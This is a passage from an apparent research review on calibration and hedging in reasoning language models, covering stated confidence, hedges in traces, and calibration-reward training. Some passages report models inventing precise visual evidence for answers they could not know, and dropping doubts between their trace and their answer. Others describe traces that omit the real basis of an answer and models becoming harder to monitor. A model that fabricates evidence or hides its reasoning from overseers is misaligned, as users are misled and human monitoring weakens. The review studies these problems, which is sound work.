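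Reasoning models did much better than chat models on LifeEval. Their average ECE was 0.037, compared with 0.150, and the correlation between their confidence and the actual probability was 0.94, compared with 0.48. However, LifeEval tests whether a model can estimate a probability that anyone could work out from a life table. A model could do this well and still miss an error in its own reasoning.

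The figures were also coarse. On LifeEval, the chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of their replies and the reasoning models did so in 61%, so a small difference between two stated figures may mean little.

Michael and colleagues planned to compare stated confidence with token probabilities. They dropped this comparison as a test of accuracy because the answer could appear in the models' written reasoning and so inflate its token probability. Welch and colleagues measured this problem. DeepSeek's models and o3 also provided no usable token probabilities.

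They still published a limited comparison for GPT-4o and two Llama models. Stated confidence was slightly better calibrated than the token probabilities, which tended to be higher. This is weak evidence in favour of stated confidence, because the written reasoning had inflated the token probabilities.

### Whether reasoning improves the reports

Reasoning models' stated confidence was better calibrated in Yoon and colleagues' comparisons, but better accuracy alone could explain this. A model that always reports 90% confidence has an ECE of 0.3 if its accuracy is 60%, and 0.1 if its accuracy is 80%. They therefore included factual questions, on which reasoning makes little difference to accuracy. On one such set, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was less accurate than its ordinary counterpart (57% against 64%), but its stated confidence had a lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721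 against 0.643).

They also interrupted each trace at every tenth of its length and asked the model for its answer and its confidence. The reasoning models' figures improved steadily as the trace went on, while those of ordinary models showed no such trend. To find out which parts of the trace mattered, they edited R1-Distill-Qwen's traces on TriviaQA and asked the model for its confidence again.

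| Trace given to the model | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the explicit assessment of confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without phrases of doubt, such as "I think" | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No trace | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Removing the alternatives and backtracking from the reasoning trace made calibration as bad as having no trace. Removing the phrases of doubt made the model more overconfident but improved its ranking of answers. Almost all its stated confidence levels were then 95% or 65%, and most of the errors were among the answers given 65%. The phrases therefore seem to affect how much confidence the model states more than they help separate right answers from wrong ones.

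The total of 33 better results in 36 comparisons is slightly too high, because the paper's tables contain one more exception. On the MMLU-Pro mathematics questions, R1-Distill-Qwen had a higher ECE than the ordinary model (0.105 against 0.094). The tables also give identical figures for two reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, which is probably a copying error. Neither problem changes the overall pattern.

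Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, varied the amount of reasoning within a single model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. They cut reasoning traces short or added the word "Wait" to extend them. On 270 questions, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56 without reasoning, barely better than chance, and 0.80 with 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning. Average confidence in right answers stayed near 95%, while confidence in wrong ones fell to about 80%.

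Here too, the gain didn't depend on better answers. On factual questions, 200 tokens of reasoning raised accuracy only from 51% to 53%, but the AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.84. Generating ten short answers, with a similar number of tokens in total, and computing their semantic entropy gave an AUROC of 0.89.

Mei and colleagues compared low, medium and high reasoning effort in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, both from early 2025. On average, calibration improved with more effort, although they conclude that models become more overconfident as they reason more deeply. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8% and expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, where extra reasoning hardly improved accuracy, ECE rose.

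The stronger evidence for their conclusion comes from questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so the ECE equals the average confidence. That average rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude between low and high effort, so both models reported more confidence in their wrong answers after a longer trace.

In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) give a formal argument for why this should happen. They suppose that a model settles on a hypothesis $h_0$ at the start and then writes a trace that depends on it. Each new token is more likely to support $h_0$ than to contradict it, and the stated confidence rises with the share of tokens that support it. Whether the answer is right depends only on $h_0$, so a longer trace raises confidence without changing accuracy.

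The assumptions largely guarantee the conclusion, because a model that never revises its first hypothesis can't become more accurate by reasoning. Hiremath and Hiremath accept that real models do revise. Their assumptions also conflict with their definition of calibration drift, in which the ECE first falls and then rises as the trace gets longer. The ECE can fall at first only if reasoning corrects some errors, which their assumptions rule out.

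The proof shows that average support for $h_0$ doesn't fall, but the inference that average confidence doesn't fall either is also invalid. Suppose every short trace has a support of 0.5, while 60% of long traces have 0.9 and 40% have 0.1. Average support rises from 0.5 for short traces to 0.58 for long ones. But if the model reports high confidence whenever support is at least 0.5, the share of high-confidence reports falls from 100% to 60%.

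Their experiment tested Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary model, on 47 trick questions with four instructions about how much to reason. The table adds average confidence, which is accuracy plus the overconfidence gap.

| Instruction | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence gap | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0.461 | 0.954 | 0.493 | 0.044 |
| Reason in two or three sentences | 0.732 | 0.981 | 0.249 | 0.104 |
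| Work step by step | 0.653 | 0.989 | 0.336 | 0.050 |
| Try several approaches and check | 0.739 | 0.984 | 0.245 | 0.015 |

The last two columns can't both be right. The ECE averages the sizes of the gaps within each bin, so gaps in opposite directions can't cancel out as they can in the overall gap:

$$\mathrm{ECE} \ge \bigl|\mathrm{Acc} - \mathrm{Conf}\bigr|.$$

The paper reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.044, but ECE cannot be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, which was 0.493. The claim that calibration first worsens and then improves rests on the reported ECE figures. The gap is simpler to compute, and it was about half as large with the most reasoning as with none, because accuracy rose by 28 points while average confidence rose by three. Even the gap is uncertain, because only 42% of all the replies were usable, and those without a clear number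 may well have been the less confident ones.

The main remaining evidence against Yoon and colleagues and Podolak and Verma comes from Mei and colleagues, and most of the conflict arises because the studies make different comparisons. The first two studies mainly compare answers given after reasoning with answers given after little or none, whereas Mei and colleagues compare more reasoning with less in models that already reason. Yoon and colleagues also found that forcing their models to go on reasoning after they had finished didn't reliably improve calibration. A model may gain most from considering a few alternatives, with little further benefit from repeating the same reasoning.

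The studies also use different measures. Mei and colleagues found that a model's ECE was high on the question sets where its accuracy was low, with correlations from −0.69 for Claude to −1 for Gemini. A model that reported the same high confidence for every question would produce a correlation of −1. The ECE in that study therefore mostly follows accuracy, and it can change even if the confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones equally well. The two favourable studies measured that separation directly and found that it usually improved.

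Reasoning can make a model's stated confidence a better guide to whether its answers are correct overall, but it can also raise the model's stated confidence in a mistake it repeats every time.

### What the number tracks

Podolak and Verma think a model's stated confidence summarizes the alternatives in its trace. To test this, they gave the traces to another model, GPT-4o-mini, which listed the answers each trace mentioned and predicted which one the original model would give. The uncertainty of that prediction separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well as the original model's stated confidence did (AUROC 0.841 versus 0.851).

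From this they conclude that the model has no internal confidence it can report directly. The result shows that the trace contains enough information to produce an equally good score, but something else could also feed into the model's figure. The correlation between the two scores was only moderate, at 0.57.

Kumaran proposes a different account, in which stated confidence mainly reflects whether the model would stand by its answer. The experimental design comes from rodent studies, in which an animal chooses between two options and then decides whether to wait for a possible reward or give up and start again. A model first answers a question. In a separate request, it sees the question and its answer and picks one of ten confidence classes. In another, it decides whether to commit to the answer, which is then shown to a fictitious user, or abstain. The confidence request doesn't mention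 that decision.

Four models answered without reasoning: Gemma 3, Gemma 4, GPT-4o and Qwen 3. The questions came from a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA and from MMLU-Pro. The confidence classes separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.65, against 0.62 to 0.80 for temperature-scaled token probabilities, but they predicted the later decision considerably better. Kumaran measures the difference as

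$$\Delta = \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{decision}} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}.$$

The typical difference was 0.13 for the confidence classes and 0.02 for token probabilities.

This difference alone doesn't prove much. If someone takes an umbrella whenever she thinks the chance of rain is above 50%, her forecast predicts perfectly whether she takes the umbrella but only roughly whether it rains, even though the forecast is about rain. Stated confidence could likewise be a poor estimate of correctness that the model then uses to decide what to do.

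To separate these explanations, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could predict. If $v_i$ is the stated confidence in answer $i$ and $\ell_i$ is its scaled token probability, a fitted straight line leaves the residual

$$r_i = v_i - (\alpha + \beta \ell_i).$$

Kumaran first removed from stated confidence whatever token probabilities could predict. If stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, and token probabilities captured that estimate, the residual would be noise and would predict nothing. If stated confidence also contained something related to the decision, the residual would still predict the decision. Kumaran then did the reverse, removing from token probabilities whatever stated confidence could predict.

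| Median AUROC across eight combinations of model and question set | Correctness | Later decision |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, token probability removed | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Token probability, stated confidence removed | 0.69 | 0.63 |

The part of stated confidence that token probabilities did not explain predicted the decision in all eight combinations, but it was no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Token probabilities are an imperfect measure of the evidence for an answer, but if stated confidence held useful evidence that they didn't capture, this remaining part should have ranked right answers above wrong ones.

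The prompts asking for a confidence and for a decision are similar, since both show the model its previous answer. Stated confidence might therefore predict the decision partly because the model reacts to both prompts in the same way. Earlier experiments make this unlikely to be the whole explanation. In Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, the models saw each question without their previous answer and could abstain as a fifth option. Stated confidence still helped predict which questions they would decline, beyond what token probabilities explained.

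Kumaran then tested whether Gemma 4's internal activations predicted the decision, using probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input. One probe was trained to predict whether an answer was right, and another to predict whether the model would later commit to it. With activations from just after the answer, before the model received the request to commit or abstain, the correctness probe reached an AUROC of 0.66 and the decision probe 0.94. With activations from the end of the question, before the answer, the figures were 0.53 and 0.68. Most of the information about the decision therefore appeared after the model had answered.

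A probe can pick up information that the model never uses, so Kumaran also changed the activations. Kumaran took the difference between the average activations for high-confidence and low-confidence answers, which gives a direction associated with stated confidence. Kumaran then removed the part of this direction shared with token probabilities, and added or subtracted the rest while the model decided whether to abstain. Pushing towards low confidence made the model abstain more often, while pushing towards high confidence had less effect, perhaps because the model already seldom abstained.

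This is good evidence that something underlying the model's stated confidence affects the decision in Gemma 4, but the test covered only 200 questions in that one model. In Gemma 3, the directions for stated confidence and token probability were too similar to separate.

The pattern also appeared in four reasoning models, including Gemini Flash 3 and gpt-oss-120B, on four sets of questions. Stated confidence predicted the decision better than correctness in 15 of 16 combinations, with a typical difference of 0.16. The residual analysis is much less informative here because token probabilities were available for only seven combinations, and Kumaran usually read them 95% of the way through the trace instead of at the final answer. On one difficult set, the models had often not settled on an answer by that point, and the reading was hardly better than chance.

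Kumaran controlled for these token probabilities and for whether the answer was right, and found that stated confidence typically kept 87% of its power to predict the decision. But these token probabilities carry so little information about correctness that controlling for them can't remove much of that information from stated confidence. The difference between predicting decisions and predicting correctness is clear in the reasoning models. It is still unknown whether that difference arises as it does in the other four models or as it does in the umbrella example.

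It is also unclear why models would behave this way. Kumaran suggests that post-training may reward a suitable degree of caution regardless of whether models are cautious about the answers they get wrong, but none of the experiments tests this.

A stated confidence of 90% from one of these models is a better sign that the model would give the answer again if it could decline than that the answer is right. Stated confidence does carry some information about correctness, with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.77 across all the models and ways of asking. A low figure is therefore a useful reason to check the answer in the best cases, but is close to chance in the worst.

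## Whether hedges in the reasoning and the answer match the model's doubt

A model's wording conveys some degree of certainty even when nobody asks for a confidence score. A reasoning model may write "maybe" and "wait" dozens of times in its trace and then answer without hedging. To test whether the wording matches the model's doubt, researchers rate how certain the words sound and compare that rating with a measure of the model's intrinsic confidence.

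### The faithful-expression score

Yona and colleagues made this comparison for short answers. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, extended it to reasoning traces. They split each trace at its blank lines and treat each block of text as a step $s$. A step has a decisiveness $D(s)$, which is how certain its wording sounds, and an intrinsic confidence $C(s)$, both between 0 and 1. The score for faithful expression is one minus the gap between them:

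$$F(s) = 1 - |D(s) - C(s)|.$$

If the wording of a step sounds 0.46 certain and the model's intrinsic confidence is 0.89, the gap is 0.43 and the score is 0.57. The score would be the same if the two numbers were swapped, although overconfident wording usually harms a reader more than overcautious wording.

Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rates how decisive each step is, guided by a set of rated examples. In these, "The answer is 100" gets 1.0, and a sentence saying that a named person was "probably" born in a certain town gets 0.689. Gemini's ratings correlated strongly with people's ratings for short sentences (0.88), but less strongly for longer passages (0.63), which are more like reasoning steps.

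A plain average of the scores on all traces would reward a model for always sounding sure. Suppose a model's confidence is 0.95 on 90 traces and 0.35 on ten, but its wording conveys 0.95 on all 100. The confident traces score 1 and the doubtful ones score 0.4, so the plain average is 0.94, even though the wording never reflects the model's doubt. Giving the two confidence levels equal weight lowers the average to 0.70.

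Gani and colleagues therefore sort the traces by confidence, divide them into groups of equal size, and weight each group's average score by the width of the confidence range it covers. This removes most of the advantage of always sounding sure, but not all of it, because the average covers only the range of confidence the model shows. If a model's confidence is spread evenly between 0.6 and 1 and every trace sounds 0.8 certain, the average gap between wording and confidence is 0.1 and the score is 0.9. So a high score is convincing only if the wording also becomes more certain as confidence rises.

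### What reasoning training does to the wording

Gani and colleagues tested seven models with 7 to 671 billion parameters on five sets of questions, covering competition mathematics, graduate-level subjects, expert knowledge, law, and stories that require several steps of inference. They ran all the tests on only two models, QwQ-32B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. Those two had average scores between 0.66 and 0.78, depending on how the researchers measured intrinsic confidence.

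The wording of the traces was a poor guide to accuracy across subjects. The small DeepSeek model answered 76% of the legal questions and 6% of the expert questions correctly, but its traces sounded almost equally certain on both (0.67 and 0.68).

To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Gani and colleagues compared two ordinary models with versions further trained on traces written by DeepSeek R1. The table shows the results on SuperGPQA, the graduate-level set. RCC and DeepConf are two measures of intrinsic confidence. RCC (recurrent confidence chain) combines the token probabilities of each step with the confidence of the steps before it, and uses the model's internal activations to decide which tokens count. DeepConf is the token confidence described earlier, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

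| Model on SuperGPQA | Decisiveness | Confidence (RCC) | Confidence (DeepConf) | Faithfulness (RCC) | Typical length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary | 0.804 | 0.841 | 0.739 | 0.821 | 800 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning | 0.463 | 0.888 | 0.787 | 0.529 | 7,300 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 0.959 | 0.911 | 0.909 | 0.884 | 800 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning | 0.584 | 0.925 | 0.822 | 0.642 | 8,100 |

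Reasoning training made Llama sound much less sure, while both measures of its confidence rose. Qwen also sounded less sure, but its two confidence measures moved in opposite directions. Gani and colleagues conclude that the training makes models sound more cautious without making the caution faithful. A model trained on another model's traces could pick up phrases such as "Wait, let me check" as a writing style and use them whether or not it has any doubt.

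The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the ordinary models don't write a separate trace, so their steps come from the response itself, which they address to a reader. Working notes would probably sound more tentative than a finished explanation even if the model's confidence were the same. Second, RCC and DeepConf both depend on token probabilities, which measure how predictable the text is. The words "Hmm, let me check that again" can be easy to predict and still express real doubt about the previous line. Gani and colleagues' third measure, based on resampling, avoids this problem, but they don't report it for these models.

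Further training doesn't always make expression less faithful. Qwen3-8B was already a reasoning model, and its traces sounded much less certain than its token probabilities suggested. A version of the same base model trained on DeepSeek R1's traces sounded more certain and had lower token confidence, so its wording matched its probabilities more closely. Its faithfulness on the expert questions was 0.785, versus 0.546 for Qwen3-8B.

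On average, prompts had almost no effect on how faithfully the two reasoning models' hedges matched their doubt. One prompt told the model to express its degree of confidence based only on its own perception. A longer prompt added that the model was precisely aware of its internal uncertainty, and listed phrases with matching numbers, such as "almost certain (0.92)". This second approach had helped ordinary models in earlier work by some of the same researchers. Accuracy often improved with the prompts, and the small DeepSeek model's rose from 63% to 77% on competition mathematics with the longer one.

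### Which inner confidence the words should match

The third measure of intrinsic confidence uses resampling. Gani and colleagues cut the trace just before a step, sample ten continuations from the model, and count how many are consistent with the original step.

The three measures can give quite different results for the same trace. In one example, QwQ-32B had to decide whether a sentence about powers of attorney overruled an earlier legal holding. It wrote that it was uncertain because it lacked details of the earlier case, then correctly answered no. The trace's average decisiveness was 0.565.

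| Measure of intrinsic confidence | Confidence | Faithfulness of the trace |
|---|---|---|
| DeepConf | 0.676 | 0.870 |
| RCC | 0.726 | 0.747 |
| Resampling | 0.880 | 0.615 |

The model wrote one trace, and whether its hesitant wording counts as faithful depends on which row one reads.

Part of the disagreement comes from scaling. DeepConf's raw values have no upper limit, so Gani and colleagues divide them by 8 and cap the result at 1. A raw value of 6.3 becomes 0.79, but dividing by 10 would make it 0.63, which is closer to the wording of a hesitant trace. Rank correlations, which don't depend on the scale, also differ. Across the steps of the traces, decisiveness correlated at 0.445 with DeepConf, 0.210 with RCC and 0.163 with resampling.

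Resampling tests whether the model would write a similar step again after the same text, so it can score a wrong answer higher than a right one. One question asked where a character would look for a logbook that someone else had moved. QwQ-32B took three steps to reach the wrong place, and resampling gave it a confidence of 1. The small DeepSeek model took 147 steps to reach the right place and got 0.535. A long deliberation can score lower because it could continue in many ways at each point, while a simple misreading is easy to repeat.

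Gani and colleagues suggest that models may not have a single uncertainty signal that words could express. Disagreement among the three measures doesn't prove this, since poor measures of a single signal would also disagree. But these three measure different things. A model can assign high probability to its next words and be likely to repeat its current step, yet still reach a different answer on a fresh run.

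It therefore makes little sense to call a hedge faithful without saying what it is faithful to. For a user, the most relevant quantity is probably the chance that a new run would contradict the answer. Yona and colleagues use this quantity for short answers, but none of the three measures for traces estimates it directly, because each one holds the text written so far fixed.

### Whether models have their own vocabulary of doubt

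A model's hedges might fail these tests only because the model uses the words differently from people. If it wrote "perhaps" whenever its confidence was about 0.9, a user could learn to read "perhaps" as 0.9. Liu and Cohan (2026, *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*) tested whether 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, use hedges this consistently on 11 sets of questions. They told the models to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain.

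For each hedge $E$, they took all $S$ sentences in which a model used it on one set of questions, and averaged the model's confidence in them:

$$\mathrm{MIC}(E) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s \,\ni\, E} \mathrm{conf}(s).$$

The marker internal confidence (MIC) of a phrase like "I think" is the average confidence of the sentences it appears in, where a sentence's confidence is the share of resampled responses that don't contradict it. If "I think" appears in three sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, its MIC is 0.7.

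The values predicted confidence fairly well on new questions of the same kind but less well on other kinds. For GPT-5, the average error in predicting a sentence's confidence from its hedge was 0.11 within a question set and 0.26 across sets. Gemini 3.1 Pro had errors of only 0.08 and 0.12, but its hedges all had similar values, so they did little to distinguish its more confident sentences from its less confident ones. In most models, a hedge also tended to have a higher value on question sets where the model was more accurate, so "probably" can indicate higher confidence on trivia than on hard science.

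The order of the hedges seemed more stable than their values. For Qwen3-32B, the rankings on different sets of questions had an average correlation of 0.88. But these rankings counted the absence of a hedge as an expression, and when Liu and Cohan removed it, the correlation fell to 0.27. It fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it hardly changed for the small Qwen3-1.7B. In most of these models, much of the stable information is in whether a sentence has a hedge, and the choice between "likely" and "possibly" adds much less.

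### How hedges can still predict errors

If the presence of a hedge matters more than the choice of words, simply counting hedges may be useful. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, tested this on seven reasoning models and three sets of multiple-choice questions. For each model, they used 90 traces without marked answers to build a list of hedges, such as "maybe" and "not sure", and a list of phrases for checking, such as "let me check". With $h$ hedges and $v$ checking phrases in a trace, they compute the ratio

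$$\mathrm{HVR} = \frac{h}{v+1}.$$

A trace with six hedges and two checking phrases has a ratio of 2, and a trace with no hedges has a ratio of 0.

Of 5,455 reasoning traces, 1,384 (25.4%) had no hedges, and 1,330 of those (96.1%) led to the right answer. The share without hedges varied greatly between models. Three of the services supplied only a summary of the reasoning, so their counts cover only that summary.

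| Model | Visible reasoning | Without hedges | Accuracy of those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Full trace | 4.3% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | Full trace | 9.7% | 96.1% |
| GPT OSS 20B | Full trace | 30.2% | 96.1% |
| GPT OSS 120B | Full trace | 25.7% | 96.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Summary | 53.3% | 98.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Summary | 50.9% | 94.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Summary | 0.9% | 57.1% |

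The figure for Gemini is based on seven traces. Pandey and colleagues also checked the 54 wrong answers by hand and judged only eight to be real failures of the model. They attributed the others to grading errors and ambiguous questions, which would raise the accuracy to 99.4%. This correction can only raise the accuracy, because it doesn't cover answers wrongly marked as right.

The absence of hedges in a trace is much stronger evidence that the answer is right than their presence is that it is wrong. Overall accuracy was about 80%, so traces with hedges still led to the right answer about 75% of the time. A reader who rejected every answer with a hedge in its trace would reject three right answers for each wrong one.

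The ratio reflects some of the differences between hedged traces. Its average AUROC was 0.751, about the same as stated confidence (0.745) and semantic entropy over ten runs (0.741). Putting the ratio and stated confidence on a common scale and adding them raised the AUROC to 0.790 with a single run.

A model can produce these results and still score poorly for faithful expression. Suppose it sounds 0.6 certain in one trace, where its intrinsic confidence is 1.0, and 0.4 certain in another, where its intrinsic confidence is 0.8. The wording ranks the two traces correctly, but each has a faithfulness of only 0.6. The hedges could help someone who knows the model's habits decide which answers to check, but taken at face value they would make the model seem much less sure than it was.

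Hedges could predict errors without reflecting the model's inner confidence. Hard questions require more working and more alternatives, which leaves more room for "maybe", and they also lead to more mistakes. Pandey and colleagues compared answers to different questions, so we can't tell from their figures whether hedges track doubt about a particular answer or the difficulty of the question. Length alone doesn't explain the result, though, since the number of tokens in the trace had an AUROC of only 0.696.

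### Doubt that rarely changes the answer

Much of the hesitation in a trace comes after the model has found the answer it will eventually give. In *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters on mathematics, science and general knowledge. They marked every sentence in which a model arrived at an answer and could have stopped. About 87% of the traces contained only one distinct answer, but the models arrived at an answer about eight times per trace on average. Excluding the last one in each trace, at least half of these sentences came just before a word such as "Wait", "But" or "Hmm".

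"Wait" is therefore poor evidence that the model is about to change its mind, though it is linked to the model's stated confidence. Cheng and colleagues asked the models to rate their confidence from 0 to 9 after these sentences, and took the difference between the average activations for high and low ratings. Adding this difference to a model's activations after an answer lowered the chance of a word like "Wait" by 22 to 34 percentage points, and subtracting it raised the chance by 36 to 42 points. Adding the difference continuously from the middle of a trace shortened the traces by about 1,300 tokens, with little loss of accuracy.

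Something related to stated confidence thus affects whether the model keeps checking, but the relationship is loose. Within a trace, the correlation between stated confidence and whether the model stopped was only 0.22, out of a possible 0.57. The models may express this kind of doubt because they aren't yet ready to commit to an answer, even when they are unlikely to replace it. That would fit Kumaran's finding that stated confidence is a better predictor of whether a model will stand by its answer than of whether the answer is right.

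### From the trace to the answer

Most users read the answer and skip the reasoning trace, so they miss any doubt that appears only in the trace. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) tested how often doubt appears only in the trace when a question can't be answered from the evidence. The benchmark contains 1,404 pairs of simulated physics scenes for models that take video or images as input. One version in each pair shows what the model needs to know. In the other, a wall hides the outcome, the video stops too early, or the question itself has no answer, as with "What is the weight of the red color?"

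Under an ordinary prompt, the sixteen models answered that they couldn't tell in only 3% to 49% of the unanswerable cases. Many of the wrong answers included invented evidence. For a video in which the object's motion was completely hidden, Gemini 2.5 Pro described the object entering from the right after one second, hitting a wall at 3.2 seconds and bouncing back. Such precise details make an answer sound better founded than a plain guess.

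Pramono and colleagues then took about 100 such failures from each of several models. For the three models with visible reasoning traces, 17% to 24% of the traces contained doubt about the evidence when the final answer did not. Another language model classified the traces, and its labels for doubt matched human labels in 89% of cases.

This clearly shows that doubt can disappear between the trace and the answer, but it covers only failures, so it doesn't show how often models carry their doubts into the answer. It also means the trace contained no doubt in at least three-quarters of the failures, so reading the trace would not have exposed them.

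Reasoning helped some models decline to answer when evidence was missing, but hindered others. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined unanswerable questions 4 to 13 percentage points more often with reasoning than without it. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL had the highest share of traces expressing doubt, at 24%, but it declined one type of unanswerable question 72% of the time, compared with 82% for the version without reasoning.

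A model may answer a question even when it has detected that the evidence is insufficient. When Pramono and colleagues told the models to answer "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort did so in 57% of the unanswerable cases, up from 10%, and wrongly declined only 1.4% of the answerable ones. In Qwen3-VL-8B, probes could also detect missing evidence from the model's activations. On kinds of scenes that the probes hadn't been trained on, their AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.91. The probes worked about as well on cases where the model had confidently made up an answer.

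Declining to answer is also a wasteful way to express doubt, because the model withholds right answers along with wrong ones. Yona and colleagues simulated a model that is wrong 25% of the time and whose confidence has an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding answers, the model would have to withhold 52% of its right answers. A hedge or caveat lets the model give those answers and still express its doubt.

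Losing the doubt matters even more when the answer goes to another program. An AI agent may pass on a search query, a choice of tool or an intermediate result, and a near-tie between two options produces the same output as a confident choice. In *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use "confidence laundering" to describe what happens when the next component relies on an uncertain decision because it arrives without any sign of doubt. Sending an uncertainty signal along with the output reduced overconfidence in every model they compared.

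Shi and colleagues consider a single number inadequate for conveying a model's uncertainty, because the receiver can't tell from it whether to search again, ask the user or try another tool. They propose passing on part of that model's internal state. People can't read internal states, but a caveat that specifies the source of the doubt can serve the same purpose for them.

### When users see only a summary

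Some products show a summary in place of the reasoning trace, and the summary can omit hedges that were in the trace. Pandey and colleagues found no hedges in 35.4% of the summaries, compared with 17.7% of the full traces. They attribute the difference to compression.

The comparison is weak because the summaries and the full traces came from different models. More than half of the summaries from Claude and Grok had no hedges, while nearly all of Gemini's had at least one, so the differences among the three services are larger than the difference between summaries and traces. A proper test would compare the same traces before and after summarising, but these three services supplied only the summaries.

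Summaries still carried some useful information. The hedge ratio had an average AUROC of 0.729 on summaries and 0.767 on full traces, and answers from Claude and Grok were very accurate when their summaries had no hedges. But when a summary has no hedges, a user can't tell whether the model had no doubts or the summary left them out.

The same problem may affect the count of lost doubts in *TRAPSBench*. One of its three models with visible reasoning was Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Pandey and colleagues saw only summaries of that model's reasoning. If Pramono and colleagues also saw only summaries, some of Gemini's failures may have involved doubts they couldn't see.

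### Why a trace can leave out what drove the answer

A full trace may also omit the doubt, or the real reason for the answer. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* points out that reinforcement learning, a stage of a reasoning model's training, explicitly rewards only a correct answer, not a valid trace. Suppose a model is undecided between two options, guesses correctly and writes a confident derivation. It earns the same reward as it would if it had said it was guessing. Pramono and colleagues suspect that rewards for fluent, committed reasoning also explain why some models override their doubts, but they didn't test this.

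The model does a lot of computation for each token it writes, and none of it has to appear in the text. An influence on the answer can work through many small choices, as in Macar and colleagues' experiment with hints, so a reader may not be able to spot it in any single sentence. Some sentences may also have little effect on the answer, like the text that Scalena and colleagues altered after a model's confidence had jumped. Summarizing the research on this question, Gani and colleagues describe reasoning traces as often only weakly coupled to the process that produces the answer.

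According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. This could undermine the most useful result on hedges, Pandey and colleagues' finding that answers are highly accurate when their traces contain no hedges. The models they studied wrote out much of their hesitation. A trace without hedges would be less reassuring from a model that had worked through its doubts without writing them down.

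## How models are trained to state their uncertainty

Most of the confidence figures and hedges described so far came from models trained for other purposes, mainly to answer correctly. Developers can also train a model to state its uncertainty.

A reasoning model learns largely through reinforcement learning. It attempts each training question several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. A right answer usually scores 1 and a wrong answer 0, whatever confidence the model states, and saying it doesn't know also scores 0. The researcher Mehul Damani, quoted in MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, says this gives a model "no incentive to express uncertainty or say I don't know".

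### A reward for accurate confidence

The remedy is to make the reward depend on the stated confidence. Suppose an answer is right with probability $p$ and the model states a confidence of $q$. If the penalty is the squared distance between $q$ and the outcome, it is $(1-q)^2$ for a right answer and $q^2$ for a wrong one. The expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

The stated figure $q$ doesn't affect $p(1-p)$, and $(q-p)^2$ is zero only when $q = p$. With $p = 0.6$, the average penalty is 0.24 if the model states 0.6 and about 0.36 if it states 0.95. Stating 0.25 gives the same penalty as stating 0.95, so understating confidence also raises the penalty.

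This penalty is the Brier score for a single answer. Used alone, it has a loophole, because a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence costs nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore subtract it from the usual reward for a right answer:

$$R = y - (q-y)^2,$$

where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. When $q = p$, the expected reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model earns most by giving the answer most likely to be right, along with its true probability.

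Some proper scoring rules leave the loophole open. Under the log loss, which has no upper limit, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn $0.5 + \ln 0.5 = -0.19$ on average, less than the 0 earned by a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that penalties with a suitable upper limit avoid this problem. Their proof is about which behaviour the reward favours, and training may not produce that behaviour.

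### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one, both or neither of these paragraphs, so that many questions could not be answered with certainty from the text. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence score. They then tested it on six other question sets covering mathematics, science, common sense and general knowledge.

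| Source of the confidence | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, new sets | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model's stated figure | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Stated figure after training on right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Average token probability of that model's answer | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 53.9% | 0.42 | 0.60 |
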